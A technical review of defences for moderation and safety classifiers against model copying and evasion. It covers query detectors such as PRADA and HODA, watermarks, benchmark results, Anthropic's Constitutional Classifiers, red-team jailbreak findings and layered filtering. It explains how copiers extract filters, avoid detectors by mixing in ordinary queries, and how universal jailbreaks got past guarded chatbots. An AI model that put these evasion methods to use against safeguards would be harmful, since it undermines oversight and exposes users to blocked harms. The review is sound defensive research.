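The simplest restriction is to return the decision without the score. This seems to hinder someone trying to evade moderation more than a rival who only wants a working product. *PRADA* (2018), a study of small image classifiers, compared copies trained on labels with copies trained on the full list of category probabilities. The probabilities raised agreement with the originals by at most 3 percentage points, but they helped more with evasion. In the test on handwritten digits, 48% of the altered pictures made with a label-trained copy also fooled the original, compared with 65% for a copy trained on probabilities. A study of text classifiers by He and colleagues found the same pattern.

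In other conditions, copies trained on labels alone are much worse. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) sent 50,000 pictures from other collections to two image classifiers. Copies of the ten-category classifier agreed with it on 80% to 81% of test pictures when it returned probabilities, and on 68% to 72% when it returned only labels. For the 100-category classifier, agreement fell from 55–65% to 25–35%. A label leaves out more when there are more categories, so hiding scores probably protects a yes-or-no filter less than it protected these classifiers.

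Rounding scores is a milder restriction. A score rounded to one decimal place has eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits, compared with 10 bits for three decimal places. But it still shows which side of the threshold a message falls on, which is what an evader most needs to know.

A service can also add random noise to its scores. If the noise is fresh each time and has a standard deviation of 0.1, a copier who sends the same message 25 times and averages the scores reduces the error to 0.02. The service can prevent this by always giving the same message the same noise, although a copier who trains on many different messages still averages out part of it. Customers who apply their own thresholds can't average out the noise in a message's score. With a threshold of 0.5, a message whose true score is 0.6 would have a 16% chance of wrongly passing.

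ModelGuard, a 2024 method that Sun and colleagues review, uses optimisation to alter scores so that they reveal as little recoverable information as possible within a fixed limit on lost usefulness. It is designed for a copier who knows about the alteration and tries to undo it. Grouping scores into bands illustrates the trade-off between hiding information and keeping scores useful. A service that reports every score between 0.6 and 0.8 as 0.7 is never off by more than 0.1, and repeating the query doesn't help the copier. With five such bands, each score carries at most about 2.3 bits of information.

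Sun and colleagues suggest that a language-model service could alter extra signals, such as probabilities, without changing its main answer. That works for a chatbot, but a judge's main answer is its score. JudgeStealer used only these written scores, which a judging service can hardly withhold.

### Raising the cost of each answer

If a service allows $r$ answers per account per day, a copier with $k$ accounts collects $Q$ answers in

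$$t = \frac{Q}{rk}$$

days. At 100 answers a day, 2,000 answers take one account 20 days and twenty accounts one day. The 600 scores that were enough to imitate GPT-5.4 moderately well would take one account six days.

Identity checks make each extra account more expensive. Suppose a service limits each account to 100 answers a day, and a verified account costs a copier $50 in fees and false documents. Collecting 2,000 answers in one day then takes 20 accounts and costs $1,000, but collecting them over 20 days takes one account and costs $50. Rate limits and identity checks therefore mainly raise the cost of copying quickly. They do little against a patient copier unless the service retrains its filter in the meantime.

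The limit must also be high enough for honest customers. A forum with 50,000 posts a day needs a limit 500 times higher than the one in the example, and at that rate a copier posing as a forum could collect 2,000 answers in less than an hour. Tight limits are more practical for people who post on a platform, since few of them write 100 messages a day.

A copier with many accounts can keep each one inconspicuous. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. To detect such a campaign, the service has to link the accounts. *FDINet* (2023) proposes doing this by measuring how the original model's internal representations of a client's queries differ from those of its training data. Accounts whose queries differ in the same way may belong to one copier, but two honest customers in the same unusual business might also look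 alike.

### Detecting copying from query patterns

#### PRADA's distance test

The detector that *PRADA* proposes ignores whether any single query looks suspicious and examines how a client's queries relate to one another. It works as follows:

1. The service classifies the new query as usual.
2. It measures the distance from this query to the nearest stored query from the same client with the same label, and adds that distance to a list.
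3. It stores the new query for later comparisons only if the distance is large enough, which limits how many queries it has to keep.
4. Once the list contains more than 100 distances, the service removes extreme values and tests whether the others follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. If they fit the curve poorly, the service raises an alarm.

The fourth step uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

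$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $a_i$ are fixed constants calculated from the normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve. The owner chooses the value below which the alarm goes off.

The reasoning behind the test is that natural queries lie at varied distances from one another, whereas many copiers generate queries by changing earlier ones in steps of a fixed size. The same few distances then recur, so their distribution has spikes instead of a smooth curve.

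Even legitimate moderation traffic may not have this smooth curve. A platform hit by a spam campaign forwards thousands of nearly identical messages to its moderation service, and the distances between them could also form spikes. The test also needs a different distance measure for text, because the original compares image pixels. Later researchers have used a sentence encoder, a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

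#### SEAT and HODA

SEAT trains an encoder to recognise similar queries and raises an alarm when a client sends too many of them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the copier sends natural queries that are unlike one another, such as photographs from a public collection. Someone copying a moderation service could likewise use a public collection of posts or chatbot prompts.

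Sadeghzadeh and colleagues designed HODA to detect this kind of copier as well. It measures how hard each query is for the original model. The owner saves several snapshots of the model during training and runs each incoming query through all of them. The query's hardness is the number of the first snapshot from which the label no longer changes. Suppose five snapshots, numbered from 0 to 4, label a message "allow, allow, block, block, block". The label settles at snapshot 2, so the hardness is 2.

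For each client, the service counts how many queries have each level of hardness. It compares these counts with the average for normal traffic, using the distance $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of counts. To set the threshold, the researchers drew 40,000 random samples of normal queries and took the largest distance among them. Data from other sources contains few easy queries, because the model saw little like it in training. A copier who uses such data should therefore exceed the threshold.

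On the image classifier with ten categories, the detectors identified these shares of simulated copiers:

| Detector | Queries watched | Copiers who altered pictures | Copiers who used real pictures from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 94–97% | 2–4% |
| HODA, 5 snapshots | 100 | 100% | 94% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 100% | 100% |

HODA flagged at most 0.02% of honest clients in this test. But the simulated honest clients all drew their pictures from the same collection as the original model's training data. Real customers of a moderation service send content that differs from its training data and from what other customers send, so a new customer with an unusual dialect or subject might look like a copier. Even at a 0.02% false alarm rate, if the service ran a check after every 100 queries, a customer sending a million queries a day would go through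 10,000 checks and trigger about two false alarms daily.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also tested copiers who knew about HODA and mixed normal pictures into their queries. When 90% of the queries were normal, the copier needed ten times as many queries in total. HODA failed to detect some of these copiers reliably within 4,000 queries, though in nearly all the other cases its success rate became high as it checked more queries. The researchers expect copiers to have little normal material, which is plausible for a specialised image service. It is less plausible for a moderation service, because much of what people write online is public.

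#### What queries alone can reveal

A simple argument limits every detector that sees only queries. Write $P$ for the distribution of query sequences that honest clients send and $Q$ for the copier's. A detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of sequences, so its detection rate is $Q(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$. The gap between the two rates can't exceed the largest gap that any set of sequences produces:

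$$Q(A) - P(A) \;\le\; \max_{A'} \big|Q(A') - P(A')\big|.$$

If the copier's queries have the same distribution as honest clients' queries, the right-hand side is zero, so the detector flags copiers exactly as often as honest clients, whatever its design.

Suppose that a random 1% of the copier's queries are of a kind that an honest client would never send. The chance that 100 queries include at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so the gap can't exceed 63 percentage points. After 1,000 queries, this limit is almost 100 points. That explains why watching for longer helped HODA against mixed queries, and why spreading queries over many accounts makes detection harder.

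The limit applies to copiers who need only ordinary queries, which can be enough for high average fidelity. But if only 5% of ordinary messages break the policy, a copier who wants 2,000 forbidden examples has to send about 40,000 messages. A detector that forces copiers to imitate normal traffic can therefore make them send about 20 times as many messages, even if it never identifies anyone.

This protection is weaker for a service that sells moderation to many companies. Some of its honest customers check only posts that users have reported, so much of what they send is forbidden. A copier who sent mostly forbidden content would resemble those customers.

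### Watermarks and lineage tests

A text watermark can help an owner prove that another model is a copy when prevention fails. Sun and colleagues tested a common type, which uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest, then makes the original model use green words slightly more often. A copy trained on the original's text may learn the same preference.

To check a suspect model, the owner collects $T$ words from it and counts the green ones, $g$. If the green list normally accounts for a share $\gamma$ of the words, the test score is

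$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, 130 green words out of 200 give a score of 4.2. Sun and colleagues treat an average above 4 as evidence of a watermark. A five-word answer can't score more than 2.2 even if every word is green, so a judge that returns little more than a number has almost no room for a watermark.

A moderation verdict has even less room for a mark. To mark a yes-or-no answer, the service would have to give some wrong answers on purpose, either letting through forbidden content or blocking harmless content. In the earlier study of planted answers, the copies didn't learn them.

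Lineage tests look for signs of copying without changing the original model's answers. The owner puts the same questions to the original and the suspect model, and checks whether the two agree more often than unrelated models do. Copying is difficult to detect this way when unrelated models already agree a lot, as language models often do, even in their mistakes.

A watermark or lineage test can at best show that someone made a copy. To run one, the owner has to find the suspect model and query it, which is feasible if a rival sells it as a product. Someone who copies the model to evade moderation can keep the copy on a private computer and submit only finished content to the service, so the owner can't query the copy. Tracing is therefore more useful against theft than against evasion.

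### A benchmark of ten defences

Most defences have been easy to overrate because their developers tested them against different copying methods. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six copying methods and ten defences under matched conditions. The originals were chatbots with 70 and 72 billion parameters that returned only text, and the copies had 7 or 8 billion. Most queries came from a pool of prompts, 80% of them real messages to chatbots and the rest questions from public tests.

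#### The copies

The simplest method, SeqKD, trains the copy directly on the original's answers. Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each response, while QEDKS generates its own questions and follow-ups. The other three methods, LoRD, SODA and GAD, also use the copy's own responses during training. Liu and colleagues measured each copy's accuracy on six standard tests, as well as the similarity of its responses to the original's. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical responses and 0 is roughly what unrelated texts score. They tried three query budgets for four of the methods:

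| Method | Accuracy (%) with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Similarity with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7 / 61.1 / 60.5 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9 / 61.1 / 61.4 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 / 61.1 / 56.3 | 0.34 / 0.07 / −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 / 59.1 / 57.7 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.35 |
| LoRD | – / 57.4 / – | – / 0.29 / – |
| GAD | – / 55.8 / – | – / 0.15 / – |

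More queries rarely improved the copies and often made them less like the original. After 100 queries, the copies produced by the four methods resembled the original almost equally, perhaps because training had barely changed the model they all started from. That model was a capable chatbot from the same Llama family as the original. Liu and colleagues don't report the starting model's scores in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the copies' performance came from copying.

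#### Query detection

The team tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. PRADA and SEAT work as described above, and MMD compares a whole batch with ordinary traffic. Each detector had to recognise the queries of two copying methods:

| Detector | SeqKD batches detected | QEDKS batches detected | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
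| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

As expected from the theoretical limit, SEAT and MMD easily recognised the generated questions of QEDKS but almost never the ordinary prompts of SeqKD. PRADA failed against both, but it normally waits for more than 100 queries, so batches of 50 were an unusually hard test.

The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because they come from only four honest batches. A detector that flagged half of all honest batches would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

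#### Altered answers

Anti-distillation methods change the original's responses to make them less useful for training. The benchmark tested three of them, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, against three copying methods. They changed the copies' accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
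| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine combinations reduced accuracy by more than about a point. ADS also reduced the QEDKS copy's similarity to the original from 0.14 to −0.07. With DOGe, the QEDKS copy became slightly more accurate and more similar to the original than the one trained on unaltered answers. An owner who had tested ADS only against QEDKS would have overestimated its protection against the simpler method.

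#### Watermarks, lineage and rewritten answers

Three of the defences, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, hide a signal in the original model's text, but none gave convincing evidence that a copy had learned it. ADFP found nothing in two of the three copies and almost nothing in the third. GINSEW's signal was never stronger than about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, which is practically zero.

The result for Radioactivity is more worrying for anyone accused of copying, because its test detected a watermark that wasn't there. The test calculates how likely the observed pattern would be if there were no watermark. That probability was about 1 in 40 million for the QEDKS copy trained on watermarked answers, and almost the same for a QEDKS copy trained on answers without a watermark.

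The lineage test, DuFFin, compared models' answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the original model's answers. The three copies agreed with the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four models used as unrelated controls agreed with it on 28% to 71%. A copy scored higher than a control in only 2 of the 12 pairings. With a useful test, copies would score higher in nearly all of them.

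This result may be due to weak copies as well as a weak test. The SeqKD and SODA copies agreed with the original slightly less often than their starting model did, so training had not made them more like the original. Three of the four controls were also somewhat related to the original, since they came from the same Qwen family.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a copier could remove a hidden signal by paraphrasing the answers, or translating them into French and back, before training on them. Both methods moved Radioactivity's result towards the value for an unmarked copy, but the test hadn't detected the mark even before the rewriting. Both also damaged the copy. With Radioactivity in use, the copy's similarity to the original fell from 0.38 to 0.17 after paraphrasing and to 0.09 after translation. Translation also lowered accuracy by more than 9 points. Someone copying a moderation service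 needs neither method, because a verdict of "block" contains no wording to disguise.

### JudgeStealer's defence tests

Sun and colleagues tested defences against the copying of judges, which are closer to moderation models than chatbots are. They first ran a version of PRADA's distance test on JudgeStealer's queries. The test would have raised an alarm if $W$ had fallen below 0.9223. $W$ was 0.9370 for the queries used to train the Llama copy and 0.9240 for those used to train the Qwen copy. The Qwen value was only 0.0017 above the threshold, though Sun and colleagues describe both values as clearly above it. A slightly higher threshold would have detected the Qwen copying but also caused more false alarms.

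When an anti-distillation defence was applied to the judge, the Qwen copy's agreement with the judge on comparisons fell from 80.3% to 80.1%, and the Llama copy's from 73.0% to 72.3%. The defence works by altering the judge's choice of words, so it probably has little effect when the copier needs only a number.

The watermark test gave a similar result. The watermarked judge, Qwen3-32B, scored an average of 6.9, above the threshold of 4. The copies scored −0.2 and −0.3, so the test would have given the owner no evidence of copying.

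Neither study used a moderation model, a content policy or a set of known misses. Both measured how well the copies performed or agreed with the original overall, but not whether a defence lowers the share of the original's misses that a copy repeats.

### The price of withholding answers

#### Reasons for users

People whose posts a platform removes need to know why, and Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires social platforms and other hosting services to tell them. When a service restricts content as illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give a clear and specific statement of reasons that sets out the facts behind the decision, the law or rule it relied on, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal.

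This duty still allows a moderation service to restrict the scores it returns. If a platform has sixteen rules, naming the one that a post broke reveals at most 4 bits, far less than thirteen detailed scores would, and the platform has to name it only when it restricts something. The law also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a spammer can't demand an explanation for every blocked message. But a moderation service that returned only "block" might not give the platform enough information to write a proper statement.

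Sun and colleagues warn that defences may also leave honest users with worse answers, higher prices and closer monitoring. Some detectors need to store a lot of private data. In a comparison by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, PRADA kept on average 471 of a client's first 500 queries. For a moderation service, those would be users' messages, including some of the most sensitive ones. HODA needs to store only five or eleven counts per client, but has to run every query through that many snapshots of the model.

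#### Auditors who look like copiers

Auditors use many of the same methods as copiers. Ajarra and Basu distinguish two common ways to audit a model for bias. An auditor can first build a copy and study that, which exposes the original to extraction, or can estimate the bias directly from a large number of answers. For groups $i$ and $j$, they define the bias as the largest difference between the model's average decisions:

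$$\mu = \max_{i,j}\big(\mathbb{E}[h(X) \mid X \in \text{group } i] - \mathbb{E}[h(X) \mid X \in \text{group } j]\big),$$

where $h(X)$ is 1 if the model blocks message $X$ and 0 if it allows it. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmless messages in each of two dialects, and the service blocks 12% of the first group and 4% of the second. The bias is then 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The auditor now also has 2,000 answers, about as many as JudgeStealer's normal budget.

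A moderation service may not be able to distinguish a client auditing its filter for bias from one copying it. Auditors often send pairs of messages that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, and SEAT treats many similar queries as a sign of copying. Automatically blocking the clients SEAT flags would make bias in the filter harder to discover.

Ajarra and Basu propose a type of audit that reveals less about the model. Their "bias probes" compare how the model treats inputs from different groups, and the auditor learns only the results of these comparisons. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate the bias accurately while several different models still fit the answers. They also proved that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, like Lowd and Meek's spam-filter problem. A copier might still find the problem easy in a particular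 case, or settle for an approximate copy. For owners who falsify answers to hide bias, the paper gives a method that still works as long as the probability of a false answer is below one half.

#### Access for researchers

Broad access lets outsiders find misses and biases that the owner has overlooked or would prefer not to publish. Restrictions hinder honest researchers most, because they use their own names and obey the terms of service, while a determined copier can open false accounts. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, and someone could use leaked answers from an honest audit to train a copy.

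Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, and a platform can ask for changes to a request if fulfilling it would create serious security weaknesses or expose trade secrets. A moderation service could similarly give detailed scores only to vetted researchers, under agreements on how to store them, and give everyone else decisions with reasons. Most copiers would then lack the scores that made copies more useful for evasion in the image and text experiments, and auditors could still measure bias.

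## Defences that still work when a copy exists

A moderation service can limit how much a copy helps an evader even if it can't prevent the copying. It can reduce the number of misses the evader could find, add checks that the copy doesn't imitate, change the filter before the evader benefits from the copy, and watch for the content the evader eventually submits. The best measurements of these defences come from chatbots that refuse questions about weapons, and testers have eventually found a way past even the best defended of these chatbots.

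### Testing a filter as if its weights were public

The most demanding test assumes that the evader has a perfect copy. The operator gives testers the filter's weights, thresholds and policy, lets them search for as long as they like, and counts how many forbidden messages they get past it. Write $A(x)$ for all the versions of a forbidden message $x$ that keep its forbidden meaning. The ordinary miss rate is the chance that the filter passes $x$ as written. The worst-case miss rate is

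$$m_{\text{worst}} = P\big(\text{the filter passes at least one } x' \in A(x)\big).$$

An evader can't exceed this rate with any copy, because the rate already includes every version that passes. An evader with an imperfect copy will usually do worse.

Testers can only show that the worst-case rate is at least a certain size. If they get 30% of the messages through, the rate is 30% or more. If they get none of 100 through, their own success rate could still be as high as 3%, and a more skilled team might do better.

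Developers usually don't give testers a copy of the classifier. In the test reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic described the system's architecture to outside testers and told them which of their submitted answers had succeeded, which a real attacker wouldn't learn. But the testers worked through the live system, which is slower than searching on a copy.

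The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found open-weight chatbots much harder to protect, partly because users can switch off the separate monitoring models. These results are a poor guide to defending a moderation service that has been copied, because having a copy doesn't let someone switch off the original.

### Training on the failures found

In adversarial training, the operator adds the messages that got through to the training data, labels them as forbidden, retrains the filter and searches again. The ideal version solves

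$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the filter, $y$ the correct label and $\ell$ the training loss. The inner maximum picks the version of each message that the filter handles worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to handle it better. Nobody can search all of $A(x)$, so in practice the filter improves on the kinds of failure that the testers happen to find.

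A recent case shows a benefit and a drawback of training a new classifier after an attack is found. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the classifiers that stop Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. By Anthropic's account, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

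Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only low-risk material, and Anthropic describes the Amazon finding this way. The margin should also help against attackers whose copies predict the boundary only roughly.

When forbidden content is rare, a wide margin blocks many harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A wider margin cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2% but raises wrongful blocks from 0.1% to 1% of harmless requests. The service then blocks 30 more harmful requests a day and about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 300 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. An operator might accept that ratio for weapons instructions but probably not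 for insults.

The blogger thezvi estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that about 5% of ordinary queries trigger Fable 5's safeguards. When the cybersecurity classifiers block a request, Anthropic softens the effect by sending it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A moderation service could similarly send doubtful posts to a human reviewer instead of removing them. By September, Anthropic reported that the successor, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocked requests less often than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards still intervened more often than those of another Anthropic model, Opus 5.

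### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best documented example of a filter that its developer has repeatedly attacked and rebuilt. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. The developers translate and paraphrase this material to expand it, have a model generate new attempts at evasion, and add harmless text to reduce false alarms.

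In the first generation, one classifier screened the user's prompt and another screened the reply. After every word fragment, the reply classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and it stopped the chatbot if the estimate crossed a threshold.

#### The first generation

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to search a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a chatbot to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

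The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any commercial service to accept. The team then built a version against chemical weapons that used less computing. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of automated attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. The widely quoted hours of human testing therefore apply to the prototype, while the low refusal figure applies to the later version. That figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals.

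Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues report none. Anthropic may have been referring to the public demonstration that, according to The Decoder, it opened to outside experts for a week in February 2025.

#### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. They then added a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. If $h_t$ stands for the activations at word fragment $t$, the probe's estimate of harm is

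$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b).$$

The chatbot has already computed $h_t$, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per fragment, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. An ordinary loss would teach the probe to suspect the harmless opening too. The team therefore averages the probe's raw scores over 16 fragments to get $\bar z_t$, and gives each position in the loss the weight

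$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99% of the weight, and the probe can still classify the first two as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, and call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In their final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then judges those exchanges on both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

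| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

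The final system clearly saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% as much as the chatbot itself. Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% is less convincing, because it compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Compared with the older design as rebuilt for the same paper, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

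The gain in robustness is uncertain too. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The four systems also guarded different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme had also found none in the two-stage system that preceded it, but experts outside the programme found at least one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

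#### What independent testers found

In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. They were becoming harder to find, however, with the expert time needed rising from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude, and shares them with the companies so they can fix them.

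These results may overstate what a general moderation service could achieve. The institute notes that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, and it found biological misuse much better protected than most other categories. Ordinary traffic contains few questions about weapons but many harmless posts that mention violence or self-harm.

The testers also spent those hours working against a live system. If a copy of the classifier checked 100 exchanges a second, it would get through 198,000 in 33 minutes, but whoever held the copy would still need the guarded chatbot to write the replies.

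### Layers that fail on different content

A second filter helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but filters trained on the same judge often fail on the same inputs. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is an encouraging exception. On about 7,000 attempts by red teamers, its scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers, although the team chose the weights on the same test set, which somewhat inflates the results for both combinations.

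The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers, with labels from another Claude-based classifier, so its independence probably comes from using the chatbot's activations as input. A copier sees only text and verdicts, so the copy can't use those activations. Platforms that moderate posts written by people have no chatbot activations to use, so they need other sources of independence.

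One way to reduce shared mistakes is to use a specialised model. *ExpGuard*, built for finance, medicine and law, beat the general guard model WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses, on test data labelled by experts in those fields. Different base models and human labels should also help, because they remove two common causes of shared mistakes. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models and found that they were good at different subjects, though all remained vulnerable to optimised attacks.

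#### Measuring whether layers fail together

In *GuardSet-X*, IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian caught 54.6% of the harmful examples about computer code, and WildGuard caught 50.3%. A service that blocked anything flagged by either model would miss between 0% and 45.4% of these examples, depending on how much the models' misses overlap. If the misses were independent, it would miss 22.6%.

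Only a joint test, with every layer run on the same messages, gives the real share of messages that pass them all. The test set should include messages altered to get past one layer, since layers that differ on ordinary content may still share a weakness under attack. If none of 1,000 messages passes every layer, the true share could still be 0.3%.

Live logs may not show how often several layers would block the same message, because many services stop checking a message once one layer blocks it. The operator can fix this by running the other layers on a random sample of blocked messages without acting on their scores.

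The arrangement of the layers matters as well. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the second stage sees only what the first stage passes on. If the first stage fails to escalate 1% of harmful exchanges and the second wrongly clears 2% of those it receives, the cascade misses

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 3\%.$$

If both stages checked everything, either could block, and their misses were independent, the combined miss rate would be 0.02%. A cascade saves computation and prevents wrongful blocks, but the second stage can't catch anything the first stage doesn't escalate. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, and the operator should send a random sample of unescalated traffic to the second stage to check what the first stage misses.

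### Retraining and rotation

A copy loses value when the original changes, but only if the change affects the misses. In the earlier example with a transfer rate of 32%, the copy passes 45 of the original's 50 misses and 95 messages that the original blocks. Suppose retraining fixes 30 of the 50 misses, in proportion among those the copy repeats and those it doesn't, and creates 30 new ones, of which the copy happens to pass three. The miss rate is still 5%, but the share of the copy's passes that also pass the original falls to

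$$\frac{18 + 3}{140} = 15\%.$$

If the operator had only rescaled the scores or made the model faster, the 50 messages would still pass and the copy would be as useful to an attacker as before. The figure to track is therefore the share of known misses that still pass after an update, which overall agreement between the old and new versions doesn't measure.

A new version of a moderation model can miss harms that the old one caught. Kang and colleagues found that newer models in a series covered more kinds of harm but sometimes got worse at familiar ones. Between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, the share of harmful examples caught rose from 7.5% to 29.0% for computer code but fell from 24.5% to 3.4% for examples based on the EU's data protection law. An operator can guard against this with regression tests, which rerun old failures on each new version. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks found in earlier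 tests of its models, and did so for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

The copier can also collect new answers after each update. Replacing 2,000 answers every month takes about 67 queries a day, within the earlier example's limit of 100 per account. If the service retrained weekly, the copier would need about 286 a day. But few services could collect labels, retrain, test for wrongful blocks and warn their customers every week. A copier who updates the old copy may also need far fewer than 2,000 new answers.

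Rotation takes less compute than running two filters on every message. The operator keeps two filters that tend to miss different messages and picks one at random for each message. Suppose the second filter also misses 30% of the harmful messages that the first one misses. A harmful message known to pass the first filter would pass a randomly chosen one 65% of the time. It would pass only 30% of the time if both filters checked every message, so rotation mainly suits services that don't have the compute to run both.

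Rotation also makes decisions inconsistent. Two users could post the same sentence and only one would have it removed, and a user could get a blocked post through by sending it again. The operator can avoid this by assigning identical messages to the same filter, though a small change to the wording could still change the result. Scheduled updates are easier to explain because everyone faces the same filter on the same day, but the new filter may remove a post that was acceptable last month even though the written policy hasn't changed.

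### Monitoring across requests and accounts

In the session that The New York Times describes, the UK institute's testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated questions before it complied. An evader can do most of this trial and error on a copy, but still has to send the finished content to the real service, which will catch some of it.

With a transfer rate of 32%, about two submissions are blocked for each one that passes. Suppose the service blocks 0.5% of an honest user's messages and 68% of an evader's, and that one account in 10,000 belongs to an evader. Each blocked message multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an evader by

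$$\frac{0.68}{0.005} = 136.$$

The probability that a user is an attacker is about 1.3% after one blocked message and 65% after two in a row. The second figure overstates the evidence, because an honest user who writes in a dialect that the filter handles badly will also have several messages blocked. Repeated blocks are therefore a good reason to review an account but a poor reason to close it automatically.

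An evader can open a new account for every message, and 32% of those accounts would then get their message through. To notice the pattern, the service has to link accounts that share payment details, network addresses or nearly identical text. When it blocks a message, it can also search recent traffic for similar messages that it let through.

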